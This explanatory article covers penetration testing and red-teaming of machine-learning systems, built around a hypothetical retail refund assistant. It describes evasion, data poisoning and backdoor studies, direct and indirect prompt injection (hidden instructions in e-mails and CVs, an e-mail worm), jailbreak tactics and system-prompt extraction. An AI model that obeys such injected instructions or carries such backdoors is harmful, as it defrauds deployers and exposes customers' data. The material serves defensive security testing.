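# Ethical hacking of machine-learning systems and the development of AI security standards

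## The basic terms of ethical hacking and machine learning

Ethical hacking is the practice of attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find flaws and report them before a criminal exploits them. Ethical hackers use mostly the same techniques as criminals. They worked on networks, websites and office buildings for decades before they did much work on machine-learning systems.

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The product is a model, which on its own only takes an input and returns an output. A system is the model together with the data, other software, tools, permissions and users around it.

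An online retailer might use a customer-service assistant that reads customers' e-mails, looks up their orders, writes replies, and can issue refunds without a person's approval. The assistant is built on a large language model, which a separate company (the developer) trained on a huge body of text. The retailer, which runs the assistant in its own business, is the deployer. A thief who wants a refund on goods he never bought has no reason to care whether the weak point is in the model or in the payment software. Attackers take the path of least resistance, as Sinha, Grimes and colleagues argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), so a tester who examines only the model, or only the ordinary software, does not imitate a real attacker well.

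### The course of a penetration test

Most paid ethical hacking takes the form of a penetration test, an authorised attack on a defined system within a fixed time and scope, followed by a report. The term is loose, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has seven definitions of it. Under one definition in NIST's *penetration testing* glossary entry, testers work from all available documentation, including source code. Under another, they mimic real-world attacks using the tools that actual attackers use, and an actual attacker rarely has the source code. Both kinds of test are common, so a buyer should ask which one is on offer.

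Before testing begins, the client and testers agree in writing what the testers may attack, by what means and at what hours, in a document called the rules of engagement. For the assistant, they have to decide whether the order database and the payment service are in scope or only the handling of e-mail, and whether the testers may trigger real refunds. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) suggests considering a separate copy of the system, with invented personal data, where a test could expose real people's details. It also warns that copies usually differ from the live system, so testers can miss vulnerabilities. This preparation takes a while. The service description of one commercial tester, Claranet (2024), places a scoping document, a statement of work, scheduling and the authority to test before the testing itself.

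The next step is reconnaissance, which NIST calls discovery. Testers collect what they can about the target, such as staff names from the company's web pages or the version numbers its software reveals, and compare this information with databases of known flaws. They would also send the assistant some ordinary e-mails to learn which topics it will discuss and whether it opens attachments.

Exploitation is the central part of the test because testers confirm a flaw by using it, whereas an automated scanner can show only that the flaw may exist. The first success often gives testers only a foothold or a new piece of information, which they use in further reconnaissance. According to NIST, most penetration tests look for combinations of flaws that give more access than any single flaw would. For example, an assistant that too readily accepts a story about a lost parcel may do no harm if the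 payment service checks every refund against the order. If the service skips that check because it treats the assistant as trusted, the two weaknesses together allow a fraudulent refund.

The report lists the findings, each of which is a flaw with the evidence for it, a rating of its severity and advice on repair. After the client makes the repairs, the testers repeat the successful attacks in a retest to see whether they still work. Claranet lists retesting as a separate stage, while NIST treats it more as a matter of timing, since a client can delay a test until after the repairs to confirm them.

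Testers may work openly or covertly. In overt testing, the client's IT staff know about the test and consent to it, while in covert testing only senior management does, so the client can see how the staff respond. Radack (2008), in *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a NIST bulletin, calls these "white hat" and "black hat" testing. The labels can mislead because elsewhere a black hat is usually a criminal, whereas a covert tester has full permission. Covert tests cost more and carry more risk, and Radack notes that they do not find every vulnerability.

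Any penetration test can damage its target, and skilled labour is expensive, so NIST thought in 2008 that testing an organisation's network once a year might be enough. That advice suits a network that changes slowly better than it suits an AI assistant whose developer may replace the underlying model several times a year.

### Red-team exercises, evaluations, audits and bug bounties

A penetration test is one of five common ways to check a system like the assistant. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) observes that writers from different fields use many of the terms as synonyms. The methods produce different results, however, so a retailer that pays for one will not get the results of another.

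A red-team exercise starts from a particular adversary with a goal. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. Against the retailer, the team might play a gang of fraudsters who want to extract 20,000 euros in a month without anyone noticing. They would e-mail the assistant, but they might also telephone the help desk, open dozens of customer accounts, or persuade a warehouse worker to confirm a return that never arrived. Penetration testing, by contrast, may take place mainly in a laboratory, according to the NIST control text that ATO Pathways reproduces. A red-team exercise shows whether the retailer's staff would notice and stop a real fraud. It is a poor way to compile a list of flaws, because the team has little reason to keep looking once it has found a route to the money.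 In AI, "red teaming" is also used for any adversarial testing of a model, though specialists dispute that usage.

Model evaluation usually means running a model on a prepared set of inputs and scoring the outputs, though *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation more broadly, as any activity that measures or analyses properties of AI models and systems or of the organisations that operate them. The developer might feed the assistant's model 1,000 e-mails, each containing a hostile instruction, and count how many instructions it obeys. The share it obeys is the attack success rate, which the developer can use to compare this month's model with last month's. But the e-mails contain only tricks that somebody had already thought of. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), a report from Microsoft's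 AI red team, raises the same objection to safety benchmarks, which measure only harms that people have already defined. The model may also be tested without its refund tool, in which case the retailer cannot tell from the score whether money would leave the account.

An audit is an examination of evidence. In Brundage and colleagues' definition, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, in order to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The retailer's auditor would ask who approved the refund limit, read the logs, interview the staff and check whether anyone repaired the flaws from the last penetration test. He might never send the assistant a hostile e-mail. This is less of a weakness than it may seem: Radack points out that testing is less likely than the examination of documents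 to reveal weaknesses in policy and configuration. (A missing rule about who may raise the refund limit is hard to find from the outside.)

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay members of the public only for the valid flaws they report. The retailer publishes rules on what they may attack. The offer may attract people with skills that no testing firm has, but nobody is obliged to take part, so a month without reports may mean that the assistant is sound or that no one looked.

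Auditors measure systems against laws, guidelines and standards. A law is binding; the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, for instance, requires US federal agencies to test their security controls. A guideline is advice, such as NIST's 2008 guide to carrying out such tests, or its report on attacks against machine learning, which NIST describes as "voluntary guidance". A standard is a document that a recognised body formally adopts, with requirements definite enough for someone else to check. One example is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The Estonian standards body, EVS (2025), listed the ETSI text as a national standard, and its catalogue entry gave "None" under directives or regulations.

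### A short history: how security testing reached machine learning

The vocabulary of red teams is much older than computers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified computer systems. Machine learning came to the subject separately, through academic research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a trained model produces the wrong output. A well-known example is a stop sign that an image classifier labels as a speed-limit sign. By 2025 this research had been under way for over a decade, and NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, counted more than 11,000 papers from 2021 to July 2024 alone.

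Practitioners took up the work more slowly. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for conventional security flaws and for adversarial inputs to the models of the time. In 2020, Microsoft, the US non-profit research organisation MITRE and several partners published a threat matrix for machine learning, which is a table of attackers' tactics and techniques. It later became MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue to which Microsoft's team now maps its own attacks. Red-teaming spread quickly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) collects six early exercises from public reports, including OpenAI's on GPT-4, Anthropic's on the first two versions of Claude, and a public exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, which Majumdar and colleagues call the largest ever. Newer models have long since replaced those tested, and the results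 are now only of historical interest.

AI red teaming and conventional red teaming had still not merged by 2025. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. None of the conventional papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported a stage of scanning or vulnerability analysis. Published papers only partly reflect what companies do in private, but a gap this complete is unlikely to be due to chance.

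### The life of a machine-learning system

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, which are numbers (billions of them in a large language model), to reduce a measure of error on the training data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised data set. Both produce a file of numbers with no written rules to look up, such as a rule for when an e-mail assistant should grant refunds. An attacker therefore has targets well before the assistant is put into use, and some remain after it is retired.

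| Stage | What happens with the assistant | What an attacker could target |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The developer gathers text, much of it from the web; the retailer saves old customer e-mails | Web pages that will end up in the training data; personal details in the saved e-mails |
| Training | The developer fits the model's parameters to the data | Data labels, training code and parameters; the finished model, as something worth stealing |
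| Fine-tuning | The retailer trains the model further on past refund cases | The pre-trained model, in which someone may have hidden a malicious function; the records of past refunds |
| Deployment | The model goes to work with a mailbox, an order database and a refund tool | Incoming e-mail; the assistant's hidden instructions; the permissions of its tools |
| Updating | The developer replaces the model; the retailer rewrites instructions or adds tools | The channel that delivers updates; new training data; changes that no tester has examined |
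| Retirement | The retailer switches the assistant off | Leftover copies of the model and the e-mails; access keys that still work |

Sources divide an AI system's life cycle differently. ETSI has five phases, from secure design to secure end of life. Majumdar and colleagues have seven, starting with inception, when it is still easy to ask whether the job needs AI at all. NIST sorts attacks on predictive models into only two stages, training and deployment, because the research literature has concentrated on those. Researchers have given retirement little attention, although ETSI has a separate principle for the disposal of data and models.

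Updating causes the most trouble for testers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the surrounding software or the users' behaviour changes, and the same must hold for a penetration test. In the early stages, the problem is access. A retailer that rents its model sees almost nothing of the original data collection and training, so any ethical hackers it hires will mostly have to start from the finished model.

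### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security professionals classify the harm an attack can do as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information. Integrity means that data and systems are free of unauthorised interference. Availability means that authorised users can access them when they need to. Sinha and colleagues hold that these categories still apply to AI, with new things to protect, such as training data and model parameters. NIST uses the same categories to classify attackers' goals, but says "privacy" instead of "confidentiality".

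The assistant breaches confidentiality if it gives one customer another's address or reveals its hidden instructions to a stranger. Availability suffers if someone sends messages that require so much computation that other customers wait for hours.

Of the three headings, integrity changes most. In a conventional database, a loss of integrity means that someone has altered a record. NIST's definition for predictive models is wider and covers any deliberate interference that makes the system work against its intended purpose and for the attacker's. For example, a fraudster might hide an instruction in an e-mail, which an AI assistant reads and follows by refunding an order that never existed. The fraudster has not stolen a password or altered a file, and all the ordinary software has worked as intended. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and lists it under all three headings, because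 a hidden instruction could also make the assistant forward the customer list or stop answering.

For generative models, which produce text or images, NIST adds a category for misuse, in which an attacker bypasses the developer's restrictions on what the model will do. For example, an attacker might get the retailer's assistant to write letters for an unrelated scam. The retailer may lose no data or money, and its customers may notice nothing, because the scam targets other people.

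## What counts as a vulnerability in a machine-learning system

In conventional software, a vulnerability is a weakness in a system's design, code or configuration that an attacker can use to break a rule the owner meant the system to enforce. For example, a login page that admits visitors without a password is vulnerable. A button in the wrong colour is a bug but not a vulnerability, because nobody gains anything by it. Testers rarely argue about such cases, since they can usually point to the faulty code and show what it lets them do.

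It is harder to agree on what counts as a vulnerability in a trained model than in conventional software. The eight-page glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy of attacks, defines dozens of terms, but not "vulnerability". *Artificial intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), the draft European standard prEN 18282, describes cybersecurity for AI as resilience against malicious third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its behaviour or compromise its security. On that view, as in conventional software, a weakness that no attacker could exploit does not count as a vulnerability.

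### How machine-learning flaws differ from software bugs

The argument for treating machine-learning flaws as a separate kind of problem rests on four claims: nobody can fully specify the right output, instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, the flaw lies in learned parameters rather than a line of code, and behaviour varies from run to run. The claims about the channel and the parameters are stronger than the other two.

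Developers use machine learning largely for tasks whose rules nobody can write down. No document lists every arrangement of pixels that shows a stop sign, so a tester cannot prove a flaw by citing the clause that the model broke. This lack of a specification is a serious difficulty when deciding what a model may write, but a much smaller one when deciding what a system may do. The retailer's assistant, for example, has some definite rules, such as that a refund requires an order. Conventional software rarely has a full specification either. The programmers of the login page may never have written "do not admit strangers", but everyone still calls it a vulnerability when the page admits them. A tester can also often find a flaw without knowing the right answer, by comparing two inputs that should get the same answer. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses a request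 containing a forbidden word but complies when the word appears as a picture made of keyboard characters. The two requests mean the same thing, so at least one of the responses must be wrong.

SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting a visitor's text into it, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database return everyone's records. This is called SQL injection, and Vassilev and colleagues see a similar flaw in applications of large language models. The model receives the deployer's instructions, the customer's e-mail and any document the system retrieves as one stretch of text, so an attacker can put commands where the data should be.

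In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous, mainly because the remedy for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database engine never treats it as an instruction. This works because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can label the data as data, or train the model to prioritise its instructions, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between the two. David C prefers to regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that an outsider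 can persuade to misuse its privileges.

This argument rests on how the models work and is not a proof. David C says only that there is a "good chance" that nobody will ever properly fix the problem. The argument also applies only to the model, and a deployer can restore some of the separation outside it. David C passes on one suggestion for doing this, which is that a model processing a stranger's e-mail should have no more privileges than the stranger. Under that rule, a hostile e-mail could still fool the assistant but could not extract a refund. An honest e-mail could not obtain one either, which largely defeats the retailer's purpose in buying the assistant. The comparison with SQL injection is therefore right about the cause but misleading about the remedy. The comparison does not apply to an image classifier, which takes no instructions.

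A programmer can fix a login page by changing the faulty line, but a trained model has no such line to change. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's parameters as they would audit open-source code. One possible explanation they mention for adversarial examples is that models rely on image features that do not match human perception. If those features predicted the label well in the training data, the model has learned what its training rewarded, so "fault" is an awkward term for the result. Two models with no parameters in common can also share such a flaw, since an input crafted on one can succeed against the other.

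Conventional software can also be flawed without containing a faulty line. A payment protocol, for example, can be insecure even if every line does what its author intended. Many flaws in AI systems are in ordinary code, and if a payment service never checks refunds against orders, a developer can simply add the check. When the flaw is in the model itself, developers can retrain the model on crafted inputs with the correct labels, though this usually reduces its accuracy on ordinary inputs. They can change the model's behaviour only by changing many parameters at once, with effects elsewhere that nobody can predict.

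Variation from run to run is the weakest of the four claims. A language model usually picks each token at random from the likely ones, so the assistant may obey a hostile e-mail once and ignore an identical one later. But security testers have long dealt with intermittent flaws. In a race condition, an attack works only if two operations happen to overlap. The attack may succeed once in 10,000 attempts, but the flaw is still a vulnerability because an attacker can try that many times. Variation affects how often a tester must repeat an attack before reporting a success rate, and has little to do with whether a flaw exists.

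### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model alone and alters an input to it. Suppose that a classifier f correctly labels an image x as a stop sign. The attacker looks for a change δ (delta) to the pixels that solves this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t

Here t is the label the attacker wants, such as "speed limit", and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. An attacker who will accept any wrong label needs only f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). Size can mean the number of altered pixels, the largest alteration to any one pixel, or the square root of the sum of the squared alterations, so a change may be tiny by one measure and large by another.

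With full access to the model, called white-box access, an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the result and shift every pixel slightly in the most damaging direction. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and try that attack on the real target. The harm depends on what the label is used for. A misread road sign may cause a crash, and misclassified malware may get past a company's filter.

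Criminals seem to have little need for the formula. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences past a face-recognition service as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

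The definitions differ in how they treat a wig, which is too large a change to count as a small δ. CEN-CENELEC defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, which excludes the wig. Its separate definition of model evasion covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, which includes the wig and, read literally, most prompt injection. In their glossary, Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave, with no limit on the size of the modification.

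### Data poisoning and model poisoning

A poisoning attack takes place before the model is finished. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data. This can be cheap because the publishers of a large dataset may distribute only a list of web addresses, and an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can replace its content. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model itself, for example by publishing a pre-trained model with a hidden malicious function that may survive a customer's later fine-tuning. CEN-CENELEC's scope clause links model poisoning to pre-trained components. Vassilev and colleagues also apply the term to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and any one of them can send a malicious update.

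Poisoning can make a model worse at everything or change its output on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then does what the attacker planned. The attacker therefore needs access twice, first to plant the backdoor and later to present the trigger. Documented attacks outside the laboratory have been cruder. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay, which learned continuously from conversations on Twitter, after users poisoned it in less than 24 hours.

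The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues limits poisoning to training, while the CEN-CENELEC draft also includes the poisoning of data that a finished model uses in operation or that a system retrieves for it. If a fraudster slips a false returns policy into the documents that the retailer's assistant searches before it answers, the European draft classes this as data poisoning, whereas the NIST taxonomy classes the poisoning of such a "knowledge base" as indirect prompt injection. Two testing firms could therefore find the same false document and report it under different categories, so a retailer comparing their reports should check the evidence for each finding before relying on its category.

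### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption, made in earlier research, that an attacker who poisons a language model's pre-training data controls a fixed percentage of it. Pre-training is the long first stage of a model's training. Under this assumption, an attacker who needs 0.1% of the data has to produce more text as models grow, so the largest models should be the safest. The study was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

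The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model had about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a ratio that earlier work had found to be the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions and ran each combination three times, producing 72 models. A poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. A model with a working backdoor would produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable each token of a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

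The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The extra clean text in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data did not protect it, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its 260 billion training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. One made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Others, which they planted by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, made the models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. With Llama, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference to the attack's success, which again depended on the number of poisoned examples.

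The experiment is good evidence against measuring poison as a percentage of the training data, at least for models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are small beside today's leading models. It did not demonstrate a complete attack. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Training a model to produce gibberish is also simple, and they leave open whether a subtler backdoor, such as one that makes an assistant misuse its tools in certain situations, would need more documents. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters, but one person could write 250 web pages. A retailer that rents the model could test it for weeks without finding the backdoor, because its testers would not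 know the trigger.

### Confidentiality attacks

An attacker seeking confidential information usually needs only the access an ordinary customer has. Each question and answer may be legitimate, and the leak appears only when the attacker analyses them.

In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data. Training reduces a model's error on the examples it uses, so an unusually small error suggests that the model has met the record before. In a simple version of the attack, the attacker guesses that record x, with correct answer y, was in the training data if

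L(f(x), y) < τ

where L is the model's error on the record and the threshold τ (tau) is the average error on training examples. This may seem a harmless thing to learn, but if a hospital trained the model on patients with one rare disease, membership gives away the diagnosis.

Model inversion means working backwards from a model's outputs to its training data. ETSI uses the term for any inference of sensitive information about that data. Vassilev and colleagues describe a narrower attack that reconstructs a typical example of a class, such as a face resembling one person's training pictures, but not the pictures themselves. Attackers can get training text more directly from a language model by typing the beginning of a passage it has memorised, which the model may continue with somebody's real telephone number. Developers cannot just forbid memorisation, because theoretical work that Vassilev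 and colleagues cite found some of it necessary for nearly optimal accuracy on new data.

In model extraction, an attacker sends carefully chosen queries to try to work out a model's architecture or parameters, or to build a copy that performs about as well. An exact copy is out of reach, according to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, but other researchers recovered one layer of parameters from commercial language models. Extraction exposes the developer's trade secret and gives the attacker some of the knowledge that makes white-box evasion easier.

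### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile instructions. Vassilev and colleagues define prompt injection as an attack that mixes untrusted input with a prompt from someone more trusted, such as the deployer, so there must be trusted instructions for the attacker to override. Their wider term, "direct prompting attack", covers any attack the user makes through prompts, including jailbreaks, which aim to get around restrictions on a model's output. CEN-CENELEC defines direct prompt injection as any crafted input with instructions that pushes a system away from its intended use. Because this definition does not require a trusted prompt, it would include a jailbreak of a model that has none.

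Many jailbreaks exploit a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse some requests, as when a user asks it to play an unscrupulous character. Others exploit gaps in the safety training. An attacker might translate a request into an uncommon language that the model can process but for which its training included few or no examples of refusal. The harm can be forbidden text, a leak of hidden instructions or, if the model has tools, an unauthorised action.

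In indirect prompt injection, the attacker only needs to control something the system will read. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it. Here the recruiter is both the user and the victim. Vassilev and colleagues describe a possible e-mail worm, in which a message contains instructions for the model in a mail program to send similar messages to all the user's contacts, whose own models may read them and do the same.

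NIST and the European standards body CEN-CENELEC define indirect injection similarly. The NIST definition, by Vassilev and colleagues, is based on what the attacker controls, while CEN-CENELEC's is based on the attacker's purpose, which is to divert the system from its intended use. Deployers who have never written down the intended use will find the CEN-CENELEC definition hard to apply.

### Hard cases

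A system prompt contains standing instructions that a deployer gives a model and normally hides from users. CEN-CENELEC classes system prompt extraction as a confidentiality attack, and Vassilev and colleagues note that companies may regard their prompts as commercial secrets. But a leak is harmless if a retailer's prompt contains only the instruction "be polite and brief". A prompt revealing that the payment service does not check refunds below 50 euros would be valuable to a thief, though the missing check is the more serious vulnerability. A good finding would therefore describe what an attacker can do with the leaked contents. Prompts leak often enough that deployers should not rely on their secrecy for anything important.

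**A refusal bypassed to obtain public information.** If a tester gets a model to explain something it normally refuses to discuss, Vassilev and colleagues would call this a misuse attack, even if the explanation is in any public library. They ask whether the attacker circumvented the owner's restriction, not what the attacker got. It is fair to rate the finding low because nobody is worse off, but it shows that the restriction can fail, and the same trick may work on a request for information that isn't public. The tester should try such a request before claiming more. If the trick works only on harmless requests, the refusal may have been a mistake.

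The assistant's output might be biased if, for example, it turns down refunds more often when customers write in imperfect English. This may be unfair and even illegal, but no attacker is involved, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude non-adversarial failures, such as inaccuracy, from their taxonomy. CEN-CENELEC likewise keeps cybersecurity separate from the protection of fundamental rights, though its draft lists "model flaws" among the things attackers may exploit. The bias becomes a security matter if someone planted it by poisoning the data, or if a fraudster learns that polished prose gets refunds approved and starts writing that way.

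Programmers often build on packages, which are ready-made code that they download by name from public collections. A coding assistant sometimes recommends a package that does not exist. This error becomes exploitable if the assistant tends to invent the same name repeatedly, because an attacker can register that name and upload malicious code under it. The next programmer who follows the recommendation will then install that code. The case fits none of the attack classes above very well, because the attacker has not touched the model, its training data or its prompts. It resembles an older trick in which criminals register common misspellings of popular package names.

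A coding assistant's tendency to invent package names is still a vulnerability if one examines the whole system and not only the model. The weakness arises when the assistant invents names predictably, anyone can claim an unused name in a public package collection, and a programmer or automated agent installs packages without checking them. Variation between runs helps the defender, because a name that the assistant invents only once is hardly worth registering. A tester could ask the same programming questions many times, record which invented names recur, and check whether the company's own tools would install them.

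## How a machine-learning system is penetration tested

Suppose the retailer hires a firm to test its customer-service assistant over three weeks. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a free online guide whose chapter *AI security testing* lists eight steps for such a test, from defining the scope to retesting the repairs. Anyone who tests ordinary websites would recognise all eight, but testers carry them out differently on a machine-learning system.

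### Agreeing the scope

The retailer and the firm first decide which parts of the system the testers may attack. The parts are the model, the application around it (the mailbox, filters and standing instructions), the data pipeline that supplies documents such as the returns policy, and the connected tools (the order database and the payment service). Testing only the model would be a poor use of the money, because the retailer rents the model and can't repair it, but can repair most of the rest. The developer's terms may also restrict attacks on the model, so the firm has to check whose permission it needs.

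OWASP advises testers and their client to agree in advance on minimum coverage, including how deeply the testers will examine each layer, and to treat any gap in that coverage as a finding. Otherwise, if a report lists no flaws in the data pipeline, readers can't tell whether the testers checked it.

Each request to a hosted model costs money, whereas an extra request to an ordinary web server costs practically nothing. The model's provider also limits how many requests a customer can send per minute, so the parties need to agree on a query budget. If the testers have 300 attack e-mails, try each in five wordings and send every wording ten times, they will send 15,000 e-mails. An assistant that calls the model four times per e-mail would then make 60,000 calls, which take nearly 17 hours at 60 calls a minute. The retailer could arrange a higher limit for the testers, who should then test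 the normal limit separately because it also slows down real attackers.

As in any penetration test, the firm may prefer to attack a copy of the system. OWASP recommends that the copy have the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the production system, since a copy with a cheaper model, or without the refund tool, is a different system.

### What the testers know at the start

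Black-box testers start with only what an outsider could find out, white-box testers with the documentation and source code, and grey-box testers with something in between, such as a customer account and a diagram of the system. Full knowledge of a machine-learning system would include the model's parameters, but a retailer that rents its model does not have these. It can give testers its own code, the assistant's instructions, the tool definitions and the logs, so they can have white-box access to the application but only black-box access to the model.

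Bullwinkel and colleagues, of Microsoft's AI red team, found that simple techniques often work as well as attacks calculated from a model's parameters, and sometimes better. Whether testers have access to the parameters therefore matters less than one might expect.

A grey-box test is probably the best value for this assistant. A fraudster can spend months learning by trial and error which tools the assistant has, but the testers have only three weeks and could read the tool definitions in an afternoon. The retailer would learn less about how hard those tools are to discover, but its security should not depend on that difficulty.

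### Threat modelling with MITRE ATLAS

A threat model sets out who might attack the system, how they might do it and what the consequences would be. MITRE ATLAS provides a vocabulary for threat models. Each column of its table is a tactic, or stage of an attack, such as reconnaissance, and the entries below it are techniques for that stage. MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, covers conventional attacks in the same way.

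Bullwinkel and colleagues use both catalogues. They describe each attack by the system, the actor, the tactics and techniques, the exact procedure, the weakness that made it possible, and the impact. They recommend starting from the impact and working backwards, because this is more likely to produce findings that matter in practice. The retailer's testers would start from stolen money or leaked addresses and look for routes to them. Two of the routes might look like this:

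| | Refund through a hidden instruction | Break-in through an attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A fraudster with a customer account | A stranger with an e-mail address |
| Technique | LLM Prompt Injection (ATLAS, AML.T0051) | Exploit Public-Facing Application (ATT&CK, T1190) |
| Procedure | Send an e-mail whose text tells the assistant to approve a refund | Send a photograph of "damaged goods" that exploits a flaw in the image-processing software |
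| Weakness | The model obeys text in customers' e-mails, and the payment service does not check refunds | The retailer has not updated a software component |
| Impact | Loss of money | Access to the retailer's internal network |

The identifiers are the ones Microsoft's team used in January 2025. MITRE revises its catalogues, so a report should state which version the testers used.

ATLAS helps testers notice stages they have skipped and lets different firms use the same names for the same attack. Testers can't use it to work out which attack is most likely to succeed against this retailer, and it won't include new kinds of attack. Some failures involve no attacker, so Microsoft's team plays ordinary users as well as hostile ones. The retailer's testers might do the same by playing a confused customer who forwards a long thread containing somebody else's cancellation request.

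### Mapping what the model can reach

Conventional testers map a network by listing its machines, accounts and open ports. For an AI assistant, they must also list every place from which text can reach the model. OWASP names user input, retrieved documents, the outputs of tools and messages from other agents. (An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions, as the retailer's assistant does when it issues refunds.)

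Some of these routes are easy to miss. For example, a customer who places an order may be able to add a note for the delivery driver, which is stored in the order database. When the assistant later looks up the order, the tool's output includes the note. The customer's text then reaches the model without passing through the mailbox, so an e-mail filter would not catch it.

Testers then record what the assistant can do and with whose authority. The assistant may need to read only one customer's order at a time, while its database account can read everyone's. Permissions can also spread between agents. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a coding assistant with a powerful access token for the code-hosting site GitHub. The token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handover, and an attacker who can talk only to that agent uses the token to publish or delete private code.

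Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a document collection and gives the relevant passages to the model before it answers. The search component should return only passages that the current user may see. OWASP recommends testing this without the model, by querying the index directly with different users' credentials. If the index returns a forbidden passage, the test fails even if the model would not have repeated it.

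### OWASP's Top 10 lists and testing guide

The testers now know what they could attack and need to decide which tests to run. OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. The ten risks are listed below in the order used in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, each with a test that would suit the retailer's assistant.

| Risk | A possible test |
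|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Hide an instruction in an e-mail and see whether a refund follows |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Write as one customer and ask for another's address |
| 3. Excessive agency | Compare the assistant's permissions with what its job requires |
| 4. Supply chain | Check the origin and version of the model and its software components |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | Try to alter the documents or saved e-mails from which the system learns |
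| 6. Unbounded consumption | Send messages that demand long computation and see whether a quota stops them |
| 7. Misinformation | Ask about returns and compare the answers with the real policy |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Try to obtain the assistant's standing instructions |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Try to reconstruct documents from the numbers that the search index stores for them |
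| 10. Improper output handling | See whether a reply containing program code runs in a clerk's browser |

The ranking is a weak guide to how testers should divide their time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had counted only recorded incidents. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but records would also be scarce if victims failed to recognise the attack, or if practitioners overrated it. The evidence for excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, is firmer. In OWASP (2026), the announcement of the list, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly.

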